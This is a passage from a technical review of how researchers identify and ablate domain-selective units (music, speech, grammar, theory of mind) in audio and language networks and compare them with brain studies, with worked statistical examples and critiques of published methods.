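Later work with a larger collection supports the view that modulation alone is largely enough to distinguish music from other sounds. *Spectrotemporal Modulation* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed formula to calculate the modulation of more than 900,000 recordings, then trained a small classifier to sort them into six classes: two kinds each of speech, music and environmental sound. The area under the ROC curve was 0.988, compared with 0.990 to 0.995 for classifiers that used features from three large pretrained audio networks. In this study, a t-SNE plot of the modulation features did clearly separate speech, music and environmental sounds.

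The gap was wider on the other measures. Averaged over the six classes, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.808 for modulation and 0.849 to 0.884 for the pretrained networks. The classifier was nonlinear and had about 1.3 million parameters, as many as Kim and colleagues' entire network. But it didn't account for the whole result, since the same kind of classifier reached an F1 score of only 0.479 when Chang and colleagues gave it ordinary spectrogram features.

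Recording conditions may have made the task easier. Most of the speech, music and environmental sounds came from separate collections, so differences in microphones or processing could help identify a class. Chang and colleagues put each speaker, musician and recording site in either the training data or the test data, not both. This prevents the classifier from recognising individual sources but doesn't remove the differences between collections.

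Modulation can't fully explain the music study's results, because the trained network did better than the Gabor filters and its units responded to quilts differently from the filters. Testing the units on model-matched sounds would check this more directly.

### Five networks and some inconsistent numbers

Many of the study's comparisons use a one-tailed signed-rank test on five networks. If there is no effect, each network is equally likely to show a difference in either direction, so the chance that all five differ in the predicted direction is 1 in 32. The test therefore can't give a p-value below 1/32, or about 0.031. The study repeatedly reports this value, which means that all five networks differed in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test couldn't give a p-value below 0.0625, so it could never reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

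The limit matters most where the study runs many tests. Comparing each of two music categories with nine others takes 18 tests, and with only five networks, none could be significant after a Bonferroni correction. The agreement across all 18 is informative, though the tests aren't independent. Ten networks would lower the minimum p-value to about 0.001, and a network this small takes little compute to train. More copies wouldn't show whether the result holds for other designs or other training data, since the copies differ only in their random start.

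The paper also contains several inconsistencies:

- The description of the ablation test gives the number of music units as 16. The top 12.5 percent of 256 units is 32, and 16 would be 12.5 percent of 128.
- The Methods section assigns 3,999 music clips and 11,010 others to the training split, and 4,539 and 10,483 to the test split. A figure legend gives the reverse. The legend is probably right, because the classifier's chance level on the test split, 0.266, equals 3,999 divided by 15,009.
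- The main text reports a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²¹¹ for the ablation, while the legend reports 0.031.
- A test that the paper calls two-tailed, comparing networks trained with and without music, has a printed p of 0.417. That is the one-tailed value. The two-tailed p would be about 0.83, which is still not significant.

The two ablation p-values come from different ways of counting the data. The numbers in the main text are consistent with 1,845 paired measurements, which could be 369 sound categories in each of five networks. Measurements from one network share the same disabled units and many of the same clips, so treating them as independent makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The test in the legend counts each network once, so it is safer.

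None of this changes the direction of a result. The number of disabled units matters most, because removing 32 of 256 units is a much larger intervention than removing 16. Kim, Kim and Jeong (2023) archived their code as *kgspiano/Music*, so others can check which number they used.

### Related work since 2024

The study appears to have no published direct replication or detailed critique. Several later papers test parts of its argument with different networks and measures.

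Orhan and colleagues tested whether a network trained on natural sounds can learn patterns found in music. They used Wav2vec2, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of a recording, and trained separate copies on speech, music and environmental sound. They then fixed the weights and presented sequences of tones. In one test, random tones were followed by a repeating sequence of 5 or 20 tones, and the researchers measured whether the network's prediction error fell once the repetition began.

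Networks trained on environmental sounds learned to detect such patterns. Networks trained on music learned to do so faster, and those trained only on speech didn't learn to at all. This supports the claim that a network can acquire some of the abilities useful for music from other sounds, although about 6 percent of the environmental data was music. The speech result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that speech helps, because adding speech to a varied collection may be useful even if speech alone isn't enough.

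Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, looked for neurons specific to classes that a network had not been trained to label, including ten genres of music. They didn't exclude music from the training data, so their work doesn't test whether selectivity for music can arise without training on music. For each neuron, they calculated how often it was active for each class, and they selected the neurons whose activity was concentrated in a few classes. In a self-supervised network with 36,864 neurons, they found an average of about 70 neurons per genre, with 26 shared between classical music and jazz.

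When Kawamura and colleagues disabled those 26 neurons, the main change they describe was an unexpected improvement in identifying country and pop. A classifier using the network's features had already identified classical music and jazz with 100 percent accuracy. Disabling 26 random neurons changed nothing. The researchers suggest that the classifier had relied too heavily on the shared neurons and so had misclassified some country and pop clips. As in the network trained without music, removing the units also affected classes other than those that activated them most.

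*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) studied HuBERT, a network trained on English speech. It used sparse autoencoders, which learn to express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, and classified the features by whether they were active more often for speech, music or environmental sounds. A music feature in HuBERT would be another example of a network preferring music without having been trained on it. But the autoencoders' training data included music, so such a feature could partly reflect what the autoencoder learned.

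Grasse and Tata (2026), in *Musical Training, but not Mere Exposure to Music*, tested several audio networks for a more specific musical ability, chroma equivalence. This is the similarity that listeners perceive between notes an octave apart, such as a low C and a high C. It differs from pitch height, the sense that one note is higher than another. They played the networks single notes from three octaves, using 30 synthesised flutes, guitars and keyboards. They measured how much each network's activations differed between every pair of notes, then checked whether the pattern of differences matched what they would expect if the network represented pitch height or chroma.

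All the networks represented pitch height to some degree. None of the pretrained ones showed chroma equivalence, including one trained on music. The researchers then continued training two networks that had learned only from speech, using 460 hours each of speech and music and the same task of predicting hidden sound. Chroma equivalence still didn't appear. It appeared in both networks after they learned to transcribe piano recordings into notes. Training on speech recognition didn't produce it, so supervised training alone wasn't the cause.

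These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, who call their units "rudimentary" music detectors, because a unit can respond more to music than to other sounds without representing how notes relate. Grasse and Tata also used a different method, comparing patterns across whole sets of activations instead of selecting individual units. They tested only two supervised tasks and acknowledge that a task unrelated to music might also produce chroma equivalence. Transcribing piano music may particularly encourage it, because the network has to separate simultaneous notes across several octaves. The same test would work on the network trained without music, because the test requires only recordings of single notes.

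## Telling domain-specific units from shared ones

The music units in Kim and colleagues' network respond more strongly to music than to other sounds, but the network also relies on them to detect other sounds. A stronger response to one domain therefore doesn't show whether a unit is domain-specific or shared. To find out, researchers have to measure the unit's response to each domain separately.

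Suppose a unit's average activation is 1.0 for music, 0.9 for speech and 0.2 for other sounds, and speech makes up 20 percent of the control set. The control average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, so the pooled response ratio is about 2.9, but the ratio of music to speech is only 1.1. A second unit that averages 1.0 for music and 0.34 for everything else has the same pooled ratio but responds almost three times as strongly to music as to speech.

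### Conjunction tests

Tsvilodub and colleagues used a strict score, the lowest of a unit's t-values against the control domains. This is a conjunction test, which a unit passes only if it prefers the target to every control domain. With 100 clips per domain and a standard deviation of 0.5, the unit that responds to speech at 0.9 fails because its t is only 1.4 against speech, despite being 11.3 against other sounds. The unit that responds to speech at 0.34 passes with a t of 9.3 in both comparisons.

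Because a unit has to pass every comparison, adding comparisons makes the test miss more domain-specific units but doesn't increase the risk of a false positive. If each of ten independent comparisons had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real preference, a unit with all ten preferences would pass only 11 percent of the time. The true figure would be higher because the comparisons share the same music clips, but a test against many domains still needs plenty of stimuli in each.

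Tsvilodub and colleagues used both stories about outdated photographs and descriptions of people as controls for their stories about beliefs. Requiring a unit to pass the contrast with each control separately should therefore exclude a unit that responds to any mention of a person, which could pass if the controls were pooled.

The paper's formula is flawed, however, because it takes the lowest signed t-value and then ranks units by its absolute value. A unit with t-values of 8, 7 and −9 would score 9 and rank above a unit with three values of 5, although one comparison goes the wrong way. Scoring any unit whose t-values differ in sign as zero would fix this. If the code follows the printed formula, some of the selected units fail the conjunction, which may help explain why the strict sets generalised less well to new stories.

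### What a non-significant response shows

A study might call a unit music-selective because its response is significantly above baseline for music but not for speech. The unit may still respond to speech. Suppose its true response, relative to baseline, is 1.2 standard deviations for music and 0.3 for speech. With 20 clips in each set, a t-test detects the music response about 96 percent of the time and the speech response only about 15 percent of the time. The study would usually call the unit music-selective even though its speech response is a quarter as large as its music response.

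Non-significant differences can also make units look shared. Te Rietmolen and colleagues avoid the first error by calling a recording site in the brain selective only if its responses to speech and music also differ significantly from each other. But they call a site shared if at least one response is significant and the difference between the two is not significant. If the data are noisy, a site that responds clearly to speech and only weakly to music can therefore count as shared.

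With this rule, the label also depends on the amount of data. With 50 clips per domain, the unit with activations of 1.0 for music and 0.9 for speech, and a standard deviation of 0.5, counts as shared because the difference has a t of 1.0. With 2,000 clips per domain, t is 6.3 and the same unit counts as preferring music.

An equivalence test avoids this dependence by testing whether the difference is small enough to ignore. The researcher chooses a limit in advance, such as 0.2 standard deviations, and calls two responses equivalent only if the 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.2, if the responses are equal, the test needs about 430 stimuli per domain to show equivalence 80 percent of the time, which is difficult with patients but easy with a network.

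### Response profiles over many domains

A response profile lists a unit's average response to each of many domains. It lets researchers compare any two of those domains and can reveal responses to domains that nobody thought to include in a contrast.

Kawamura and colleagues summarise each profile by its entropy, which measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over the classes. For each class, they find the share of clips that give the neuron a positive activation, then divide these shares by their sum so that they add up to 1:

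entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the rescaled share for one class, and the sum runs over all classes. With four classes, the entropy is 0 for a neuron active in only one, 0.69 for a neuron equally active in two, and 1.39 for a neuron equally active in all four. The rescaling hides how active the neuron is overall, so a neuron active for 1 percent of music clips and nothing else also scores 0. The researchers therefore exclude the least active neurons and require the rest to be highly active for the class in question.

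Entropy also depends on how finely the researcher divides the domains. If the list contains ten genres of music and one class of speech, a neuron equally active for all ten genres has an entropy of 2.3 and looks unselective, while a neuron active for speech alone scores 0. Someone looking for music units would need to combine the genres into one class first.

Profiles can show that a neuron responds to acoustic properties shared by sounds with different labels. When Kawamura and colleagues compared two collections of everyday sounds, the neurons for trains in one collection overlapped more with those for wind in the other than with those for trains. Similarly, the neurons for coughs overlapped more with those for dogs than with those for coughs. The researchers suggest that train recordings often contain wind noise and that some coughs sound like barks.

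A flat profile, such as equal responses to music and speech, can mean that a unit is shared or that neither domain affects it much. *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026) examined the audio-processing parts of three models and found that most neurons responded almost identically to real recordings and to noise. A profile therefore needs a baseline, such as noise or silence, to distinguish shared responses from constant activity.

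### Measuring overlap against chance

Researchers can also select units for two domains separately and count how many appear in both sets. If the two selections are unrelated, the expected overlap is:

expected overlap = size of set 1 × size of set 2 / number of units

Two independent top-1-percent sets from 131,072 units would share 1,310² / 131,072, or about 13 units, on average. The standard deviation is about 3.6, so an overlap of 30 would almost never occur by chance. Some studies report overlap as a share of each set, while others use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of units in both sets by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 that share 50 units have an overlap of 50 percent but a Jaccard index of 0.33.

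The formula assumes that every unit is equally likely to be selected, which is often untrue. For example, Kawamura and colleagues found 26 neurons shared between classical music and jazz. Two random sets of 70 neurons, the average per genre, would share about 0.1 neurons if drawn from the whole network. But the researchers chose only from the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, roughly 350 to 370. Two random sets of 70 drawn from that group would share about 14, so the observed overlap is about twice the relevant chance level rather than 200 times.

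Using the same control stimuli for both contrasts also inflates the overlap. Suppose no unit has any preference, and a researcher compares music with a set of everyday sounds, then compares speech with the same set. If a unit's activation happens to be low for the everyday sounds, both of its scores will be high. If all three sets of sounds are the same size, the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the top 1 percent of units for music and for speech would share about 170 of their 1,310 units, instead of the 13 expected by chance. Using a different half of the everyday sounds for each contrast removes this effect.

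Overlap also has an upper limit, because two selections for the same domain rarely agree completely. If the sets selected using each half of the music stimuli share 80 percent of their units, an overlap of 70 percent between music and speech is close to the highest the method could find.

### Shared units for grammar

The most extensive overlap study on language models is *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the units selected for every pair of their 67 grammatical phenomena (2,211 pairs) in models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The average overlap ranged from 0.05 percent to 86 percent. The two phenomena with the highest overlap both test whether a determiner and its noun match in number, one by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner.

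The phenomena fall into 12 categories based on linguistic theory. The table gives the average overlap for six of them, as a percentage of the selected set. The overlap expected by chance is 1 percent, so each figure is also the number of times chance level.

| Category | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between determiner and noun ("these cats") | 68.9 | 10.1 |
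| Agreement between subject and verb ("the cats sleep") | 40.3 | 9.5 |
| Agreement between a word such as "herself" and its noun | 23.1 | 7.8 |
| Ellipsis (leaving out words the reader can supply) | 13.6 | 4.5 |
| Irregular verb forms | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Quantifiers such as "every" and "at least" | 2.1 | 3.0 |

Only agreement forms a clearly distinct group. The paper reports that overlap across all 12 categories is higher within categories than between them (one-tailed p = 0.031), but the two-tailed value would be about 0.06. The three agreement categories account for most of the difference in overlap.

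Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the models have no generic units for grammar. This is supported by the fact that no unit was in the top 1 percent for all 67 phenomena. But one unit in Google's Gemma model was in the top 1 percent for 52 of them, and for every category in the table, the overlap with other categories was at least three times the chance level. So some units respond across much of grammar, though they may be responding to surprising words in general. The agreement units overlapped less with units for other kinds of grammar (5.7 to 8.2 percent) than with units for odd meanings.

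According to the paper, the pattern also holds in Russian and Chinese. The Russian results support this, since each agreement category shared 22 to 26 percent of its units with the other agreement categories. In Chinese, however, the overlap was only 0.5 to 2.5 percent, close to chance, although phenomena within one agreement category shared up to 32 percent of their units. One reason for the low overlap between categories may be that the benchmark includes the match between a noun and its classifier, a word used in counting. Classifiers depend on properties such as shape and animacy, so they may require different processing from the number of a pronoun.

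Units also overlapped across languages. In Gemma, agreement phenomena in Russian and English shared 10 percent of their units on average, compared with 2.2 percent for Chinese and English. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more of their units for subject-verb agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.46. The reported p-value, about 10⁻⁸³, was calculated as if the 1,586 language pairs were independent, although each language appears in many of them. Languages with similar grammar also tend to have related vocabulary and a shared script, and either could contribute to the overlap. Czech and Serbo-Croatian, which had the highest overlap at 72 percent, are both Slavic languages.

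### Theory of mind and pragmatics

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether language models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They removed units selected for theory of mind and measured the effect on both abilities in 20 models.

Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on both abilities, by 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics on the scale of the statistical model. However, removing an equal number of units with almost no preference caused most of the same drop. Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance by only 0.06 more for theory of mind and 0.07 more for pragmatics. Both differences were statistically credible, so the two abilities seem to share some units, but the part of the effect specific to those units is small.

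It is less clear that the shared units are social. The researchers predicted that removing the units would spare general language, and they count the lack of a credible drop on two general language benchmarks as support. But the estimated drop was 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35, which includes effects as large as those on theory of mind and pragmatics. The data also didn't confirm their prediction that pragmatics would suffer more than general language. In selected models, removing the units harmed entity tracking (keeping track of where objects are) about as much as it harmed social reasoning. Following who knows what in a story also requires keeping track of objects, so this may be part of what the two abilities share.

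Only units selected using stories about beliefs or economic games did more damage than the control units. Units selected using stories about communicative intent did not, even though these stories are the closest to pragmatics. For these stories, the model has to judge whether a remark is literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless, and the researchers recorded activations just before the answer. If the correct answer differs systematically between the target and control stories, the contrast could select units that represent the upcoming answer. That would fit with these units being in the models' last layers.

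### Speech, music and other sounds in audio networks

An early approach for audio was to vary the network's design. Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018), in *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior*, trained networks to recognise spoken words and musical genres. The best network shared its early layers between the tasks and then split into separate pathways for speech and music. This shows that separate later processing can help, but because the researchers built the split into the design, it doesn't show whether an undivided network would develop separate units.

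Recent studies of large audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings, look for separation within a single network. They focus more on speech and everyday sounds than on music. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied animal sounds and three properties of speech (emotion, the speaker's gender and the language spoken) in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*. For each label, such as "angry" or "dog", they selected the neurons that responded most distinctively to matching recordings and those that responded most distinctively to written descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry."

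The two sets overlapped far more than expected by chance for every label. Some of the shared neurons might respond to any recording and any description rather than to the label, so Lin and colleagues compared matched pairs, such as angry voices with descriptions of anger, with mismatched pairs, such as angry voices with descriptions of sadness. Matched pairs shared significantly more neurons for animals, emotion and language in all three models. For gender, the test couldn't give a p-value below 0.5, because there are only two ways to pair two labels.

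The study also shows why selecting units before comparing representations can help. Cosine similarity is a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. When the researchers used it to compare all the neuron activations at once, whether the labels matched explained less than 10 percent of the variation between pairs. When they compared only the selected neurons, whether the labels matched explained 9 to 92 percent of the variation, and more than it did with cosine similarity in every model and task.

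Disabling the overlapping neurons gives some evidence that the models process animal sounds and speech separately. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on animal sounds began to fall after the researchers disabled 1,745 of the neurons selected for animals. Average accuracy on the three speech tasks began to fall only at 36,014, though the average could hide an earlier fall on one of them. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, both began to fall at 5,973 neurons, so the separation isn't common to all such models.

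*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that neurons selected for emotion in one dataset have some effect in others. This makes it less likely that the neurons respond only to quirks of one dataset, but it doesn't show whether they are also used in other domains.

Aparin and colleagues did include music, but they again used a pooled contrast, classifying their sparse-autoencoder features by comparing each domain with the other two combined. One of their measures is the share of recordings in which a feature is active at least once, so it also favours domains with long recordings. A feature active at random in 1 percent of time frames would appear in 63 percent of recordings with 100 frames and in 99 percent of those with 500.

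### Speech and music in the human brain

Brain studies disagree about how much neural processing speech and music share, partly because they measure different things. A voxel contains many thousands of neurons, so it can look shared even if every neuron in it is specific to one domain. Suppose half of a voxel's neurons respond at 1.0 to music and 0.1 to speech, and the other half do the reverse. The voxel's average response is then 0.55 to both.

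Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015) addressed this problem in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*. They recorded fMRI responses to 165 natural sounds and modelled each voxel as a mixture of a few response patterns, called components, that all voxels share:

voxel's response to a sound = sum over components of (voxel's weight × component's response to the sound)

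The method estimates the weights and the components together. It doesn't use the labels "music" and "speech", so the researchers didn't have to choose a contrast in advance. It produced the six response patterns that Norman-Haignere and McDermott later used with their model-matched sounds. One pattern was selective for music and another for speech, and the six together explained over 80 percent of the variation that wasn't measurement noise. Selectivity for music was weak in the individual voxels and became clear only after the decomposition.

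The method still depends on assumptions. Many sets of components can fit the same data equally well, so the researchers favored components whose weights across voxels were far from a bell curve. They also chose the 165 sounds, and a component can reveal only distinctions that those sounds contain.

In *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022) applied a similar decomposition to recordings from electrodes in patients' brains. They again found separate components for speech and music, and one that responded almost exclusively to music with singing. Some individual electrodes showed the same preference. A contrast of music with speech would not have identified this component, because song has features of both. To find it, they had to measure responses to instrumental music, speech and song separately.

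te Rietmolen and colleagues reached a different conclusion using electrodes in 18 patients. Of the sites that responded to speech or music, about 70 percent counted as shared and 3 to 15 percent as preferring one domain. The selective share was about 30 percent for slow brain rhythms but only 6 to 12 percent for the fast activity that best reflects the firing of nearby neurons.

Several choices in this study made it more likely that responses would be classified as shared. The researchers classified each recording site as a whole instead of separating the populations within it, and they counted responses as shared when they found no significant difference. When they required a site to show no response to the other domain in any of six frequency ranges, the proportion of selective sites fell from as much as 8 percent of all sites to about 2 percent. They called a brain region selective in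 a patient only if every responsive site there was selective for the same domain. If each of ten sites independently had a 90 percent chance of being selective, the region would fail this test 65 percent of the time.

The stimuli also differed. The patients heard only one story and one piece of instrumental music, so the study couldn't have detected selectivity for song. The researchers say their results are compatible with selective populations inside regions that respond to both domains.

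Osorio and Assaneo (2025) emphasise the separation between music and speech in *Anatomically distinct cortical tracking of music and speech*. They reanalysed recordings from 30 people who had watched a film with passages of speech and music, and measured how closely brain activity followed the rise and fall of the sound's energy. A site can respond equally strongly to speech and music while following only one of them closely, so their result and that of te Rietmolen and colleagues can both be correct.

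## Testing selective units by removing them

A unit can respond to music even if no later layer uses its response, so researchers ablate (disable) units to find out which ones a network relies on. They can disable any exact set of units and restore them afterwards, whereas comparable evidence in people comes mostly from brain damage or magnetic stimulation, which affect whole regions.

### Choosing units, values, controls and tasks

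The researcher first decides which units to disable. Setting a residual-stream coordinate to zero after block 10 erases everything the model has added to that coordinate so far, although later blocks can write to it again. Setting a neuron to zero removes only that neuron's contribution.

The next choice is which value replaces the unit's activation. Suppose the activation averages 12 for music and 10 for other sounds, and half the clips are music. The table shows how much each replacement changes the activation for a typical clip.

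| Replacement | Value | Change for music | Change for other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −12 | −10 |
| Mean over all clips | 11 | −1 | +1 |
| Mean over the other sounds | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| Activation from one clip of another sound | about 10 | about −2 | about 0 |

Setting the unit's activation to zero disturbs the network almost as much for speech or rain as for music, because the activation is only 2 higher for music. Replacing the activation with its mean over the other sounds removes that difference and little else. The last method, activation patching, copies the activation from a second input, ideally one that differs from the first in a single respect.

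A unit's mean activation can be an unusual value too. If the activation is 5 half the time and −5 the other half, its mean is 0, a value it never takes. Patching uses a value the network did produce, though it may not fit with the other activations.

The selected units also need a comparison set. Most studies use random sets of the same size. A closer match would use units from the same layers whose activations change by similar amounts when disabled.

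The tasks should include at least one from the target domain and one from outside it. The intact network has to perform well above chance on both, because otherwise removing units could not lower its performance much.

### General damage and double dissociation

Suppose two networks recognise music and speech equally well. The table shows invented accuracy losses, in percentage points, after researchers disable different sets of units.

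| Network | Units removed | Loss on music | Loss on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Music units | 20 | 18 |
| P | Speech units | 17 | 19 |
| Q | Music units | 20 | 2 |
| Q | Speech units | 3 | 19 |
| Both | Random units | 1 | 1 |

In network P, disabling the music units lowers performance on music by 20 points, compared with 1 point for random units, so the network needs them. But it also lowers performance on speech by 18 points, so the damage is not specific to music. A study that tested only music would get the same result from both networks.

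Network Q shows a double dissociation, in which disabling each set of units mainly harms that set's own domain. Disabling the music units lowers performance by 20 points on music and 2 on speech. This result alone would be weaker evidence, because music recognition might be the more fragile ability, and any damage would then affect it more. But disabling the speech units harms speech more than music, so fragility isn't the explanation.

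A convincing result requires each set to harm its own domain more than it harms the other domain, and also more than the other set harms that domain, as in network Q. Suppose removing the music set lowers the music score by 20 points and the speech score by 2, while removing the speech set lowers them by 22 and 30. Both sets meet the first requirement, but the speech set harms both abilities more than the music set does. The two sets could be doing the same general damage to different degrees, if music recognition fails under light damage and speech recognition only under heavier damage.

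Drops in accuracy on different tests aren't directly comparable. A 20-point drop from 90 percent on a two-choice test removes half of a network's advantage over guessing, while the same drop from 45 percent on a four-choice test removes all of it.

With more than two domains, the results form a larger table. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selected neurons for each of seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B, disabled each set separately, and measured the increase in negative log-likelihood in all seven languages. Negative log-likelihood rises as the model gives less probability to the correct next token. Disabling the English neurons raised it by 1.47 on English Wikipedia text, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell to less than a quarter of its former value.

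Disabling the neurons specific to Chinese raised the measure by only 0.01. Most of the neurons that mattered for Chinese also mattered for other languages, mainly Japanese. Disabling a set shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the measure by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. A researcher who looked only for Chinese-specific neurons could have concluded that the model had no important neurons for Chinese.

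### The earlier dispute over image networks

Researchers had already debated whether selective units matter in image classification networks. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) disabled units and found that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicted how much the network's performance depended on it. They concluded that good performance may not require highly selective units.

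Measuring a unit's importance by overall accuracy can hide damage to specific classes. If a network classifies images into 1,000 equally common categories and one unit matters only for butterflies, losing that unit can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much removing it affected overall accuracy, but found that selectivity did help predict the damage to individual classes.

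Morcos and colleagues also found that replacing activations with zero did less harm than replacing them with the mean. Their networks used ReLU, so zero was a common activation and meant that a unit was inactive. Zero does not have that meaning for a coordinate of a language model's residual stream.

In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2021), Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training instead of removing units afterwards. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity. In one network, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and in another, reducing it raised accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested. Networks can therefore learn to classify images with units that are much less selective, but an ordinary network may still use the selective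 units it has.

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained one network to recognize both faces and objects, then ranked the filters in each layer by how much removing each one harmed each task. In the later layers, removing the filters that ranked highest for faces mainly harmed face recognition, and removing those that ranked highest for objects mainly harmed object recognition. Nothing in the network's design required this double dissociation. Because they ranked filters by the damage from removing them, their result doesn't show that a contrast in activation would have found the same filters.

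### Removing the language units of ten models

The most influential ablation study of contrast-selected units in language models is by AlKhamissi and colleagues, presented at the NAACL conference in 2025. They selected units with their contrast between sentences and non-words, then disabled between 0.125 and 1 percent of the units in ten models. For comparison, they disabled three random sets of the same size in each model, drawn from the unselected units.

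They tested the models on three collections of language tasks. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, while GLUE includes tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The table gives the average score across the ten models and three collections, calculated from each model's published results.

| Share of units removed | Language units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125 percent | 61.0 | 73.1 |
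| 1 percent | 44.8 | 70.9 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 0.8 for removing 0.125 percent of the language units and 0.1 for removing random units. With 1 percent removed, several models did little better than chance on BLiMP, where they had to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. The damage was also obvious in the text the models produced. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally completed the familiar sentence, but without its language units it mostly repeated "fool".

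Removing 0.125 percent of the units (46 in Gemma-2B and 163 in Llama-3.1-8B) lowered Gemma-2B's scores by 24 points on average and Llama-3.1-8B's by less than 2. The claim that a tiny set of units supports language therefore fits some models much better than others.

Like the brain's language regions, the language units responded most strongly to ordinary sentences and least to scrambled non-words, while random units showed a different pattern. The language units also predicted activity in those brain regions better than random units did, but only when the sets of units were small. When the sets contained 1 percent of each model's units, as in the largest ablation, the difference wasn't significant for either brain dataset.

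The ablation shows that the models need these units for language tasks, but not that they need them only for language, because every test was a language test. To check this, researchers could disable the units and measure how well the model predicts ordinary text, computer code and equations. If the units serve natural language in particular, the predictions should worsen most for ordinary text. Testing the model on non-language tasks posed in words wouldn't help, because a model without its language units fails those too.

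### Whether the method of removal explains the damage

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that the ablation by AlKhamissi and colleagues doesn't establish a language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't state the value they substituted for the units' activations, but Hanna and colleagues describe it as zero. They argue that because activations in a language model are seldom zero, zeroing a unit can put the model in a state it never normally enters. Its performance may then fall whether or not the unit contributes to language processing.

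More specifically, Hanna and colleagues are concerned about outlier units, whose activations can be up to 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer. Even storing these activations with less precision can badly damage a model. They suggest that the contrast may have selected outlier units because their activations are so large, and that disabling these units caused the damage.

Hanna and colleagues also object that Zhang and colleagues, in a 2024 study of a "core linguistic region", didn't check whether the harm was selective. The same objection applies to AlKhamissi and colleagues, since they tested the language ablation only on language tasks.

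Large activations alone don't give a unit a high rank, so the argument about outliers is partly wrong about how the contrast selects units. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 also multiplies the difference between its averages and the standard error of that difference by 20, so t doesn't change. An outlier can still rank highly if it responds consistently more to sentences.

The argument about damage is stronger, because disabling an outlier can affect all the other coordinates. Most language models rescale the residual stream before it enters each block, often by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 60 and the rest are 1 or −1. The root mean square is about 1.37. Setting the outlier to zero lowers it to about 1, so the other coordinates enter the next block about 37 percent larger.

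One result for random units fits this account. Removing a random 1 percent of units lowered Gemma-2B's score by 9.4 points on average, while no other model lost more than 2.9. That average covers three random sets, so one set as damaging as the language units would be enough to produce it. If each of the model's 18 blocks had one indispensable coordinate in its output, at least one of the three sets would include such a coordinate about 42 percent of the time. Some units outside the language set would then also be critical, though the published averages can't confirm this.

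In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, zeroing the top 1 percent of units for a grammatical phenomenon lowered performance by 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 for random units. When activations were replaced with their mean instead, the losses were 7.88 and 5.82 points. Removing the selected units did about the same damage either way, so zeroing didn't exaggerate their effect. But the gap between selected and random units shrank from 5.9 points to 2.1, because replacing random units' activations with their mean did much more damage than zeroing them.

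The mean may have been an unusual value for many coordinates. If a coordinate is 500 at the first token of a text and 0 at the next nine, its mean over the ten tokens is 50, a value it doesn't have at any of them. Whatever the cause, replacing a coordinate with its mean isn't always less disruptive than setting it to zero, so a study should report results for both.

### Better-matched control units

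Random sets of units drawn from the whole model don't control for depth. Selected units often cluster in certain layers, and later layers can sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones. Two studies have matched controls by layer.

- *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled 5,228 neurons selected for grammatical categories, about 1.1 percent of the total, and used the same number of random neurons in each layer as a control. Disabling the selected neurons changed the part of speech of the next predicted word in 41.2 percent of cases. This measure counts any change, including a switch from one acceptable continuation to another.
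- Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Computational Components Contribute Disproportionately to Hierarchical Processing in Language Models*, selected units that respond to the structure of phrases and sentences, fewer than 0.4 percent of the total. Disabling them drove accuracy on a Chinese reading test towards chance, while disabling layer-matched random units had no significant effect. Reading comprehension depends on many abilities, so the result doesn't show that the damage was specific to sentence structure.

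The study of neurons for seven languages has the most closely matched control. Its random neurons matched the selected ones in layer, number and how much the ablation changed their activations, but ablating them did only about 1 percent as much damage. In that study, neither depth nor the size of the disturbance can explain the effect of the selected neurons. But the study tested feed-forward neurons, selected by a method that compares whole distributions of activations, so the result may not extend to residual-stream units selected by t.

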